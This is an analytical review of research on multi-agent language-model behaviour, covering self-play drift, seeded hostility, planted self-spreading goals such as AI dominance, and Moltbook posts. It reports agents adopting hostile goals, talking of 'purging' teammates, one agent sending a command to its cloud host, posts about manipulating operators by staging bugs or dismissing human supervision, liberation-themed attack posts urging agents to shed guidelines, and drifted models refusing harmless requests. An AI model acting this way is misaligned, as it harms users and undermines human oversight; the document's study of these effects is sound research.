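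A judge model scored the style of each message. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began doing the same. In a debate about phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised the insight and began to reflect on the exchange in the same way.

Agents with opposing roles became more agreeable as a debate went on. Between the first and last few turns, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, rebuttals fell from 16% of argumentative moves to 6%, and negativity fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Even Grok, the most combative model, became less negative. These debates contained no planted hostile messages, however, and hostile content may pass between agents differently.

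The agents' opinions did not become steadily more extreme either. After each turn, Ko and Geiping asked every agent to rate statements on its topic from 1 to 5. Neutral discussants settled at ratings typical of their model, with Grok on the supportive side and Haiku below the midpoint. In mixed debates, some agents moderated their views, some changed sides, and Grok kept its position.

### Feedback between partners, or a loosening persona

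In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed that a feedback loop explains the Claude conversations. As Ko and Geiping summarise it, each copy returns a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies, and the small increases compound. If each message contained 10% more spiritual language than the one before, for example, the level would roughly double after seven messages and be 17 times as high after 30. The growth must eventually level off, since a message can't be more than entirely spiritual, and that plateau is the end state.

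The rival explanation is that the assistant persona, the helpful character in which developers train a model to reply, weakens as a conversation grows longer, and the model falls back on some other habit. Ko and Geiping cite two studies as evidence. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 70B had drifted significantly within eight rounds of chatting with itself. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", along which models drift during long conversations, especially ones that turn reflective or involve vulnerable users.

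Both accounts explain why the mystical language needs many turns, so the seven-turn conversations don't favor either one. A better test is a long conversation with a partner who adds nothing new. Anthropic ran this test on Mythos Preview with a user who wrote only "hi". For about seven turns the model was confused and remarked on the pattern. It then began to entertain itself with stories, fun facts or newsletters, and made them more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi".

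This partner had no enthusiasm to intensify, so escalation doesn't require two agents that encourage each other. The model could still have been influenced by its own earlier messages, which stay in its context, much as repetition influenced people in Brauer and colleagues' experiments. The conversation also ended much as self-play did in several other Claude models, which suggests that the collapse into emoji may come from the conversation's length as much as from the partner.

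The feedback account also has trouble with traits that don't grow. Six of Ko and Geiping's models began with similar flattery scores, between 0.34 and 0.40. By the last turns, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 had risen to about 0.54, while Claude Haiku, Grok and Nemotron had fallen to between 0.15 and 0.28. If conversation only amplified initial traits, all six should have risen. The account can fit these results if each model has its own rate of amplification for each trait, but then the differences between models explain most of the outcome.

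The persona account doesn't easily explain GPT-4.1 nano, whose copies were still offering each other formatting help at the end. If the account is right, safety training might also weaken along with the persona. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested this by placing a finished conversation in a model's context and then sending the model 300 harmful requests about hazardous science. The share of safe answers rose in all five models that had room to improve, though only marginally for GPT-4.1 nano. Mysticism probably isn't the main reason, since a conversation about arithmetic had the same effect on DeepSeek. Perhaps a model's tone can drift from its persona while the model keeps refusing harmful requests.

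Neither explanation shows why models from four developers end up in the same meditative style. Their training texts may all lean toward that style, and the prompts helped by telling two AI systems to discuss whatever they liked. A mixture seems most likely, in which a model keeps extending the style already in its context and its partner nudges the direction. Researchers could measure the partner's influence by pairing Opus 4 with a scripted partner that is polite but flat, then checking whether the mystical stage still occurs and at which turn.

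### What an end state says about a model

End states recur across runs and differ between models, so they are evidence about the model that produced them. For example, a transcript in which the speakers keep returning to their inability to end the conversation is good evidence of Mythos Preview. Because end states recur, they also depend less on chance than a single post does.

But self-play is a very unusual situation. Anthropic screened 250,000 transcripts of real users trying an early version of Opus 4 and found 1,787 conversations with signs of extreme happiness or joy. A cluster about philosophical exploration of consciousness made up 3.87% of these, which is about 70 conversations, or one in 3,600 of those screened. The true rate is higher, because the screen would have missed calm discussions of consciousness, but it is still far below the 90–100% that Anthropic saw in self-play.

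The conversation can also change how a model answers ordinary questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions in a survey that Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave it about its view of the world. With one of its own 60-message conversations in context, it declined all 42, saying in one reply that it would not go back to "performing certainty". Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests after a conversation as before it.

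A disposition is defined as a weighted average of how likely a behavior is across situations. In these results, the behavior is very likely in long conversations between two models, a situation that has almost no weight for a model that mainly answers people. Whether such behavior counts as a disposition is disputed. The weight is certainly larger for agents that an operator leaves to talk among themselves for hours.

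Conversations between different models are weaker evidence about either one, because each model influences what the other writes. Pairing a model with Haiku raised its score for commenting on the conversation by 0.15 on average, which is more than Qwen 3.5's entire score of 0.12 when it talked to itself.

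## Experiments on how hostile talk spreads between agents

In the long conversations between two models, nobody added hostile messages, and most of the exchanges grew friendlier or stranger. Researchers who want to study hostile talk therefore usually add some themselves. They can test whether a hostile message makes the next agent more hostile by comparing a thread that contains one with a matched thread that doesn't. They can learn whether hostility appears without being introduced only from the threads where nobody added any.

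### One hostile reply in a thread

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated Reddit-style discussions with GPT-4o mini. Each of 200 discussions began with a real post from a politics forum and ran twice, once with the first agent to reply instructed to be hostile and once with it instructed to be constructive. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both runs. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each message for toxicity from 0 to 1. The averages exclude the first agent's messages, so they measure only how the others responded.

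In the simplest layout, a single line of replies, later messages averaged 0.269 after a hostile first reply and 0.0008 after a constructive one. The table shows the average after hostile replies in each layout. After a constructive first reply, no layout averaged more than 0.0011.

| Layout of the thread | One hostile reply | Several hostile replies from the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 0.269 | – |
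| Branching tree | 0.108 | 0.226 |
| Tree with cross-links | 0.035 | 0.156 |
| Very wide branching | 0.025 | 0.061 |

Hostile messages made later agents more hostile, but unevenly. In the single line, most messages were mild, while one in twenty scored above 0.93. The effect was weaker in wider threads, probably because each agent also read many civil messages.

Hostility spread through these threads but weakened along the way instead of escalating. The last message in the single line averaged 0.14, about half the average for all the later messages. When agents could see only the message they were answering, the last one averaged 0.02, so seeing the original insult seems to do a good deal to sustain the hostility.

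### Hostility that survives a summary

Many agents keep a running summary instead of rereading a whole conversation. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving each agent a summary of up to 80 words plus the message it was answering. The summariser was told to capture the discussion's tone as well as its key points. A summary might accurately report that the discussion had become heated without containing an insult. All the summaries had toxicity scores below 0.5, the usual threshold for toxic text, but the replies that followed averaged 0.141 in the hostile threads and 0.001 in the constructive ones.

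The difference of 0.14 overstates the summary's effect, because each agent also read the preceding message, which could itself be hostile. In another run, agents read only the summary, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The average rise over the constructive threads was 0.012, yet one message in twenty scored at least 0.68, which alone would make the average at least 0.034. A summary can probably pass on some hostility, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It also varies by model. When agents read both the summary and the preceding message, the difference was only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 8B.

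Filtering the finished summaries left most of the gap, because few of them looked toxic enough to trigger the filter. Removing hostile messages before the summariser read them cut the gap to less than 0.001, though this also removed hostility from the thread itself.

A post in a civil thread may still be a response to provocation stored in the agent's memory. A solo baseline therefore has to start with an empty memory as well as an empty thread.

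### Exaggerated copies of hostile people

Agents can also pick up hostility from samples of human writing. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had six models imitate 1,186 real users of X who had posted about the 2024 US election. Each agent answered a post that the user had also answered. In one condition the model received only a score for the user's political leaning, and in the other it received the user's name, biography and 30 of their posts.

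Each reply's percentile was the share of the 30 sample posts that were no more toxic than the reply. Replies that matched the user's usual range would average near the 50th percentile. For nearly all the models, the replies centred above that point, and many replies from Google's models were at least as toxic as the most toxic sample post.

A person's reply in a political argument may be harsher than their average post, so the ranking could overstate the exaggeration. Comparing the agents with the users' real replies avoids this problem. About 5% of the human replies were toxic, and only the two Google models clearly exceeded this rate when the prompt included samples. So the evidence that models in general exaggerate hostility is weaker than the ranking suggests.

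The models exaggerated other traits too. DeepSeek wrote neutral replies 71% of the time when given only a neutral leaning, but only 13% of the time when given a neutral user's posts. It also used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the people it was imitating.

These results are compatible with the fading hostility in the simulated Reddit threads. A reply at the 80th percentile is more toxic than 24 of the 30 sample posts but can still be milder than the other six. If such replies became the next agent's samples, the typical sample would grow harsher with each round. But each agent in this experiment wrote isolated replies, so nobody has shown that this happens.

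### Agents that adopt a planted goal

Unlike a planted insult, a planted goal might lead agents to recruit others. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (*Mind Viruses*, August 2026) studied ideas that cause the agents adopting them to pass them on. Teams of six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one agent in each team started with a planted goal. Some goals were mostly benign, such as protecting whales, and others were hostile, such as AI dominance over people. An agent counted as converted if its memory file clearly advocated the goal.

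Hostile goals generally spread less well than benign ones, though results varied by model. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the AI-dominance goal, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Both kinds of goal spread poorly when the agent given the goal could reach the team only through one intermediary.

In the runs with hostile goals, agents later talked about converting or "purging" teammates that had not adopted the goal. Such talk was fairly common among Gemini 3 Flash agents. It occurred between the seeded agent and its teammates, and also between agents that had both started with ordinary instructions. The latter is better evidence of contagion, because neither agent had been told to be hostile. The hostility may still have come from the goal itself, since at least one planted text already portrayed agents that kept to their assigned work as disloyal.

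Harmful actions were much rarer than harmful talk. An agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted it in only one of 20 trials. The researchers had selected the planted texts for how well they spread, so these rates apply to a deliberate attack rather than to ordinary conversation.

Planted ideas could also become less hostile as they spread. In a second set-up, agents met in pairs, and the software wiped their conversation history after each meeting. Some ideologies stayed nearly intact through ten meetings. Others kept spreading but became milder, as agents restated them in their own words and merged them with the agents' default instructions to be helpful. For example, one message about AI supremacy turned into an offer to write monitoring scripts.

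Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. Telling agents that they were on a social network also made them more suspicious of what they read. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a simulated forum modelled on Moltbook and could not get a planted idea to spread through posts alone. Unrelated posts diluted it, and agents that did adopt it passed on a weakened version. This suggests that results from private conversations may overstate how easily ideas spread on a public forum.

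### Threads in which nobody planted hostility

Wang and colleagues' constructive threads come closest to showing how agents behave when unprovoked. Toxicity stayed near zero in every layout, even though the opening posts came from a politics forum. But these threads had only a few levels of replies, and the first agent was told to be constructive. If a hostile tone can spread, a constructive one presumably can too. A better control would give the first agent the same neutral instructions as the other agents.

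The agents that Nudo and colleagues gave only a political leaning also wrote few toxic replies, whichever model they ran on. They were answering real posts about an election, so the topic alone didn't make them hostile. The experiment tested only first replies, so it doesn't show what happens as a group keeps talking.

The main results in *Mind Viruses* include no team without a planted goal, so they give no baseline rate for talk of purging teammates. That rate would probably be close to zero among agents busy with code, but a control would still be useful because the judge that identified such talk may sometimes misread ordinary talk about deleting files or processes.

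### Competitive games with and without a malicious player

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, used the same games to study hostility with and without a planted hostile agent. Three copies of a model played five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain by betraying the others, and could exchange short messages before each decision. In one setting, all three had a default instruction describing them as competitive game players. In the other, one had the default instruction, one was told to value others' well-being, and one was told to win by any means, including deception.

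Before and after each game, the default player answered yes-or-no questions about its character. Four sets of questions covered antisocial traits: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, a belief that ends justify means, and a willingness to manipulate people. The table gives the average change across the four sets, in percentage points, calculated from the figures Chang and colleagues report for each set.

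| Model | All default players | With a malicious and a benevolent player | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | 24.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | 1.3 |

The last column is evidence about contagion, which was strong in Llama, moderate in DeepSeek and nearly absent in the other two models. The column may understate the malicious player's influence, because the same setting also included a benevolent player.

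In the first column, where no player was malicious, antisocial answers appeared in DeepSeek and Llama, while Qwen became less antisocial. But the games reward betrayal, and one version threatened the lowest scorer with shutdown. A player might answer more cynically after such a game even if its partners had been simple programs. Neither setting includes a player with scripted partners, so the results can't separate the effect of the other agents' talk from the effect of the game.

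The default instruction probably also contributed. When the researchers repeated each player's standing instruction before every turn, the default player's average score rose by 33.5 points instead of 22.8 in DeepSeek, and rose by 8.5 points instead of falling by 6.5 in Qwen. Chang and colleagues argue that repeating the instruction fails because it leaves out a model's unstated cooperative traits. A simpler explanation is that the repetition kept reminding the model that it was a competitor. When the researchers added statements of the cooperative traits that the model had shown before the game, DeepSeek's scores returned to roughly their starting level, which fits both explanations.

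The models gave these answers to a questionnaire while they could still see the game's transcript. The answers show that competition can change how some models describe themselves, but they don't show that the players wrote hostile messages.

### The claim that safety always erodes in closed groups

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, makes a far more general claim about unseeded groups, that no society of agents can keep learning from itself, stay cut off from people and remain safe at the same time. The paper supports this with a theorem, an experiment and a reading of Moltbook posts.

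The theorem concerns models that generate text, retrain on that text alone, and repeat. Let π* be the ideal distribution of outputs by human safety standards, and P_t the distribution that the group produces in round t. The distance between them, summed over every possible output z, is

D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) × log(π*(z) / P_t(z))

It is large when the group rarely produces outputs that are common under the ideal.

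In each round the group generates N samples. A kind of safe output with probability p is missing from all of them with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 37% if p is one in a thousand and N is 1,000. The proof assumes that retraining on data without this kind of output, or anything similar, makes it rarer on average. It is then more likely to be missing from later rounds, so it tends to disappear and the distance grows.

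This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't justify the word "always" in the paper's subtitle. It applies only once some safe outputs have become rare, and the decline in their probability is an assumption. Another step in the argument shows that an isolated group can't gain information about the human standard, but this doesn't rule out the group keeping the information it already has.

The distance can also grow without any unsafe output, as the team acknowledges. Suppose the ideal is an even mix of two safe styles of reply. A model that uses one style 99% of the time and the other 1% never writes anything unsafe, yet its distance is about 1.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that writes unsafe text 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the two safe styles has a distance of 0.11, so by this measure the harmless but repetitive model is about 15 times further from safety.

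The theorem also does not require a group. The agents in the proof never read one another's messages. They only train on a pool of text, and the proof would work equally well with one model training on its own output.

Agents based on Qwen3-8B went through 20 rounds of two kinds of learning. In one, a questioner and a solver retrained on each other's feedback. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to make a model answer harmful requests) fell in both. The harmfulness of the retrained agents' answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the attacks were already quite effective at the start. Truthfulness also fell in both, more steeply in the agents that relied on memory.

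The experiment has no control group. Further training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, so some of the decline might also have occurred after 20 rounds of training on outside data. A comparison with a single agent filling its own memory would have shown whether the discussions mattered. The tests measured compliance with harmful requests and knowledge of facts, but not hostility between agents.

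Neither result supports the view that Moltbook is a closed society whose safety is decaying. The theorem doesn't apply because, as Kahn notes, the models there do not retrain on what they read. The network also isn't isolated, since people write the agents' instructions and prompted most of the viral posts. The memory arm of the experiment is the closest match, because forum agents often keep notes. Its clearest decline was in truthfulness, which would make it more relevant to Moltbook's invented lobster religion than to its manifestos.

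The Moltbook evidence is a handful of selected threads, but showing erosion would require comparing rates of unsafe posts early and late in the network's life. Some of the examples also fit the interpretation poorly. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* counts one thread as a collusion attack, although the replies to a leaked password-like key warned others not to use it and advised replacing it. In another thread, a single bot responded to a call to overthrow humanity by posting the same bland compliment about software architecture several times.

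In the most worrying example, a thread on a proposal to destroy human civilisation, some agents justified the idea as a hypothetical and added details. The opening post was already hostile, so the thread is at most evidence that agents go along with a hostile message, as they did in the seeded experiments, and not that a group can become hostile on its own.

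## Hostile talk on public networks of agents

In controlled experiments, a hostile message made the next agents somewhat more hostile, and agents rarely turned hostile when nobody planted any hostility. Moltbook, a public network of agents, allows a check outside the laboratory. Researchers have collected the posts that about 148,000 agents wrote there in its first month, under instructions from thousands of people. The record mixes spam, coordinated accounts and human prompting with what the agents wrote by themselves, but it still provides evidence about how common hostility was, who was behind it and whether it grew as agents answered one another.

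### How common hostility was

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) made the most direct count in *Agents in the Wild*. They searched 137,485 posts from 28 January to 5 February 2026 for keywords and found 646 anti-human posts (0.47%) and about 21 times as many pro-human ones (13,644, or 9.92%). Li's *Moltbook Illusion*, which traced the viral stories mainly to human prompting, also used keywords and found that 0.43% of posts in the first days were anti-human.

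Keyword matching is a rough guide to attitude. Li's anti-human list included "humans are" and "obsolete", so it could flag a post saying "humans are kind" and miss a threat phrased in other words. Zhang and colleagues don't give their list, and they describe the anti-human posts as often satirical. Their pro-human count may be inflated too, because Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", and an agent that did so wasn't necessarily expressing warmth toward people. Li found "my human" language in 17.2% of early content.

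Classifiers don't rely on fixed word lists, but their results vary widely depending on what they were built to detect. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) applied two classifiers to 232,000 posts from the first 12 days. One sorted posts by polarity and labelled 13.9% negative or very negative. The other identified the strongest emotion in each post, which was anger in only 63 posts, or 0.03%. A complaint about a broken tool can be negative without being angry. A manifesto in measured prose might not register as angry either, much as the groups discussing moral dilemmas used calmer words while accepting more harm.

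Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, measured something narrower, which they call conflict. They had GPT-5.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, mark text as conflict only if it contained confrontational, insulting or offensive language directed at someone else. Disagreement alone did not count. When the opening post was civil, 3.6% of comments were conflict. Agents' comments had far less conflict than human comments on Reddit, although posts by agents and humans had similar rates. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, used a classifier that labelled 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative connection to the post they answered, and 0.01% as conflicting with it.

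*How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring contempt for people. Its corpus, exported in April, held 1,084,831 posts and 1,111,020 comments by 103,408 agents. Software picked out sentences that mentioned humans and were phrased as generalizations, such as "humans tend to", and dropped posts about cryptocurrency. GPT-5.1 then judged that 10,943 of the remaining 17,343 sentences generalized about humans. Slightly under half of these (5,248) evaluated humans on competence, morality, friendliness or autonomy. The rest were mostly neutral remarks about what people believe, want or habitually do.

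Of the evaluative sentences, 73% were negative and 68.5% were about competence. The typical negative claim was that humans can't understand, notice or verify what agents do at machine speed. This is disparaging, and Xu and colleagues worry that repeating it could weaken respect for human oversight, but it is much milder than a call for a purge. The roughly 3,800 negative sentences appear in at most 0.35% of the corpus's posts.

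The table shows how much each figure depends on what the researchers counted.

| Study | What they counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Posts to 5 February | Keywords | 0.47% anti-human |
| Li | Posts before the late-January shutdown | Keywords | 0.43% anti-human |
| Brach and colleagues | Posts from the first 12 days | Polarity classifier | 13.9% negative |
| Brach and colleagues | The same posts | Emotion classifier | 0.03% mainly angry |
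| Feng and colleagues | Comments under civil posts | GPT-5.1-nano | 3.6% conflict |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Links between comments and posts | Argument classifier | 0.01% conflicting |
| Xu and colleagues | Sentences evaluating humans | GPT-5.1 | 73% negative |

The 73% describes the tone of sentences that judge humans, while the 0.47% is the share of all posts that contain anti-human keywords, so the two figures are compatible. A headline that quoted only the 73% would be badly misleading.

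Spam also distorts percentages by inflating the total number of posts. Feng and colleagues found that 57.2% of all posts in their month of data were machine-readable instructions for a token-trading scheme, including 356,389 posts on 9 February. Leaving out all the trading posts would make the share of any other kind of post in that corpus about 2.3 times as large. Li describes his collection as complete up to 10 February, but it holds only 226,938 posts, fewer than the trading posts Feng and colleagues date to 9 February. At least one of these collections must therefore be incomplete or misdated.

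Even after generous corrections, probably at most a few posts in a hundred were explicitly hostile toward people. Xu and colleagues also searched separately for openly hostile posts and sorted them into recurring themes. In some posts, agents discussed manipulating their operators, for example by staging bugs. In others, they called human supervision a weak checkpoint, described humans as obsolete, or imagined liberation as replacing humans. Xu and colleagues describe this set as small but give no rate.

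### A few accounts and a great deal of attention

Xu and colleagues checked whether a handful of prolific agents produced the negative sentences. If author i wrote a share s_i of them, the effective number of authors is

N_eff = 1 / Σ s_i²

N_eff is the number of equally productive authors that would give the same concentration. If one author wrote half of the sentences and ten others wrote 5% each, N_eff would be about 3.6 rather than 11. N_eff was 199 for the negative evaluative sentences. The most productive author wrote 3.2% of them, and the top ten wrote 16.9%.

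Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the pattern isn't the work of a few accounts. But 199 is a small share of 103,408 agents, and one person can run many accounts. Li cites security researchers at Wiz, who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or synchronized activity, in 13.7% of the agents they studied.

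Attention was much more concentrated than authorship. The four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data were titled "NUCLEAR WAR", "Awakening to Autonomy", "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" and a Chinese phrase meaning "path to autonomy". Zhang and colleagues class all four as social engineering, which here means using the language of philosophy and liberation to urge agents to throw off their guidelines. They report a mean score of 309 for posts containing attacks, against 51 for normal posts. However, their detector flagged at most 15,915 attack posts, so the scores of those posts total at most about 4.9 million. If the top four posts are among those flagged, as seems likely, they account for at least 56% of the attack posts' total score.

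Three of the four came from accounts called SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li independently identified these three and a fourth account, WinWard, as a likely bot farm. These four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in his first collection period, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which suggests several operators or deliberately varied prompts.

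The scores are also an unreliable measure of what agents liked. "NUCLEAR WAR" had 730,718 upvotes in a dataset of 27,269 agents, and another popular post described a flaw in the voting system and included working code that cast 50 votes at once. The scores of the highest-scoring calls to liberation are therefore weak evidence of what ordinary agents preferred. The "TOTAL PURGE" manifesto had a score of only 190, though it drew 2,966 comments.

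### Reading authorship from posting times

People could not post on Moltbook through the normal interface, but they could tell their agents to post, and for a time a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Li tried to use timing to distinguish the agents' own activity from human prompting. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at set intervals, a cycle known as the heartbeat. At each heartbeat the agent reads the feed, decides whether to post, and goes back to sleep. A person can prompt it at any hour, so Li reasoned that human involvement would make the timing irregular.

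He measured irregularity by the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts / mean gap

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0. An account with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean gap but a CoV of about 1.3. Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as leaning autonomous, those above 1.0 as leaning human, and those in between as ambiguous.

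Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 (18%) had the five or more posts required for classification. Of these, 15.3% leaned autonomous, 54.8% leaned human and 29.9% were ambiguous.

Li then searched for the first use of keywords for six viral themes: consciousness, the lobster religion, anti-human manifestos, cryptocurrency, secret languages and talk of "my human". None began with a clearly autonomous account. The accounts that started the consciousness, religion and cryptocurrency themes posted at irregular intervals. The first anti-human poster had a CoV of 0.881, in the ambiguous range. Li could not classify the other two accounts by timing.

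This result is weaker than it sounds because only four originators were classified. If human prompting had no special role in starting the themes, and the four were a random draw from classifiable accounts, 15.3% of which are autonomous, the chance of finding no autonomous originators would still be about 51% (0.847⁴). The first post containing a keyword may also be unrelated to the posts that later went viral.

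For the anti-human theme, Li relied mainly on what happened after the platform shut down and reopened. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%, a 7.2-fold drop and the largest among the six themes. His rule counted any theme that fell by more than half as probably seeded by humans, unless the platform had suggested it. Yet the "my human" theme, which the platform had suggested, also fell 3.9-fold. A theme that had just been in the news would also tend to fade without any change in who was prompting.

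### The shutdown as a test of the method

Moltbook went offline on 31 January after the security flaw came to light, and it reset every agent's access token when it reopened on 3 February. Li treats this as a natural experiment because the disruption happened to separate two groups, as a designed experiment would. He reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after reopening had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. He concludes that people returned first and that the timing measure therefore works.

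Some of Li's details conflict. He calls the shutdown 44 hours long, but the times he gives are about 68 hours apart. He also reports that the share of regular accounts jumped to 47.9% in the days after reopening, which he attributes to heartbeat-driven agents returning before their human operators. That explanation contradicts the first finding. Since every agent needed a person to renew its token, the order of return mostly shows how quickly operators noticed the reset.

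The shutdown may also have created some of the irregularity it was supposed to test. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for about five days, and the shutdown interrupts it once. Its record has 29 gaps of 4 hours and one of 68. The mean gap is 6.1 hours, the standard deviation is about 11.5 and the CoV is about 1.9, so this regular agent would count as leaning human. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second, but not the gap left by the shutdown. Many accounts that posted soon after reopening had probably also posted before the shutdown, so their records would contain this gap. That could account for much of the 87.7%.

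Ordinary operation can produce the same error. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, OpenClaw's heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default and Moltbook's instructions told agents to check in at that interval, whereas Li gives a minimum of four hours. If an agent checks regularly but posts at only some checks, its gaps vary even when nobody intervenes. If it posts at each check with a fixed probability p, then

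CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that checks every half hour and posts on average every four hours has p = 1/8 and a CoV of about 0.94, which is ambiguous. To fall below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks. OpenClaw also runs on the owner's computer. An agent that posts every two hours for half the day, then stops while the laptop is closed overnight, has a CoV of about 1.02.

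Scripts can also be mislabelled as autonomous agents, since a person can schedule a script to post at fixed times. Accounts that Li labelled autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about every two hours, more often than his four-hour minimum would allow. Some may have been simple scripts.

Li tried to confirm the measure with other signals, but neither promotional language nor the characteristics of the owners' X accounts were significantly associated with posting regularity. He interprets this as evidence that the signals capture different kinds of human influence, and he acknowledges that he had no posts whose true origin was known. The percentages are best treated as rough, and the 54.8% probably overstates how many accounts people were prompting by hand.

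Evidence other than posting times also suggests human involvement. Li cites a 404 Media investigation that found outsiders could post as any agent. He also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, though owners switching off their computers at night would also produce some of that pattern.

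A person involved in a hostile post may have typed the whole message, told the agent to write something shocking, or only told it to post now. In the first case, the message is no evidence about the model. In the second, it shows that the model will write hostile text on request. In the third, the model produced the wording itself. Posting times can't distinguish these cases, and regular timing doesn't rule out an operator who wrote a hostile persona into the agent's standing instructions.

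### Hostility within a thread

Feng and colleagues tested whether conflict early in a thread predicted more of it later. Conflict made up 3.6% of comments under civil posts and 13.7% under hostile ones. It made up 25.9% of replies to hostile early comments, compared with 11.1% of replies to other early comments. They conclude that conflict is contagious among agents.

The rise resembles the one in Wang, Goyal and colleagues' simulated Reddit threads, but there the experimenters planted the hostile message in otherwise matched discussions. On Moltbook, a post about a divisive subject could attract hostile comments even if the post itself was not hostile, and one operator could write both the post and some of the comments. The Moltbook data are therefore consistent with contagion but do not show how much of the difference it explains. Most comments under hostile posts were still not hostile.

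The hostility also did not build up. Most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a restrained style in which agents disengage instead of escalating. That is plausible, but they need to compare it with the reply rate for civil comments. An early study of Moltbook that Li cites found that over 93% of all comments received no reply, so silence after an insult may show nothing about how agents handle insults.

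Threads on Moltbook were too shallow for arguments to develop. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments answered the original post directly, and only 0.09% were two or more levels below that. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. An agent typically wakes, reads the feed, comments and moves on, and no step sends it back to defend itself. Turn-by-turn escalation requires the same agents to take several turns, which they seldom did here. Agents in private conversations or shared projects exchange many messages and may behave differently.

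Agents seldom endorsed hostile posts in their replies. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of replies to attack posts, 4.9% complied with the attack, 7.5% warned against it or reported it, and 17.0% discussed the content as an interesting philosophical question. The rest, about 70%, were neutral. Zhang and colleagues see the philosophical replies as a sign of weakness, because an agent that treats a harmful proposal as material for debate may be easier to draw in.

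Agents may still pick up particular words. Xu and colleagues found 36 posts that used dehumanizing labels such as "meatbags" and received comments. In 11 of them, commenters used the same kind of label, and five of these commenters had never used one before. This suggests imitation, but the sample is very small, and the count would include commenters who mocked or quoted the label. Xu and colleagues also do not report how often agents start using such words under other posts.

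### Hostility over weeks

If agents were radicalizing one another, hostility should have risen as the network aged. The closest thing to such a rise came in the first days, when the average sentiment score measured by Zhang and colleagues fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours as the network grew from 149 agents to thousands. An influx of spam and newcomers can lower an average without any agent changing its tone, and a score near 0.10 is still slightly positive.

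Later measurements show no upward trend. The anti-human share in Li's data fell after the shutdown. In Xu and colleagues' data, between about 40% and 46% of generalizations about humans were negative in each ten-day period. Neither result supports the claim that closed agent societies inevitably lose their safety, although the data cover only a few weeks and Moltbook was never closed.

Individual agents didn't change much either, according to Li, Li and Zhou (2026) in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They converted posts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared the first and second halves of each agent's history. Agents with at least ten posts changed only modestly, the most active changed least, and the changes had no common direction.

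The study then examined whether agents learned from votes. It measured whether an agent's next block of posts moved toward its earlier best-scoring posts and away from its worst-scoring ones. Randomly shuffling the scores gave almost the same results, so votes had no detectable effect. The study also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its later posts were no closer to the one it had commented on than chance would predict.

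These tests measure what a post is about more than how harsh it is, so they could miss a change in tone on the same subject. They also cover agents' own posts, whereas the strongest differences were in conflict rates in comments. An agent has the earlier messages of a thread in its context while it takes part, but it may keep little or nothing of them once it moves on. Hostility can therefore spread briefly within a thread without causing much lasting change, which fits Kahn's point that the models did not learn from what they read.

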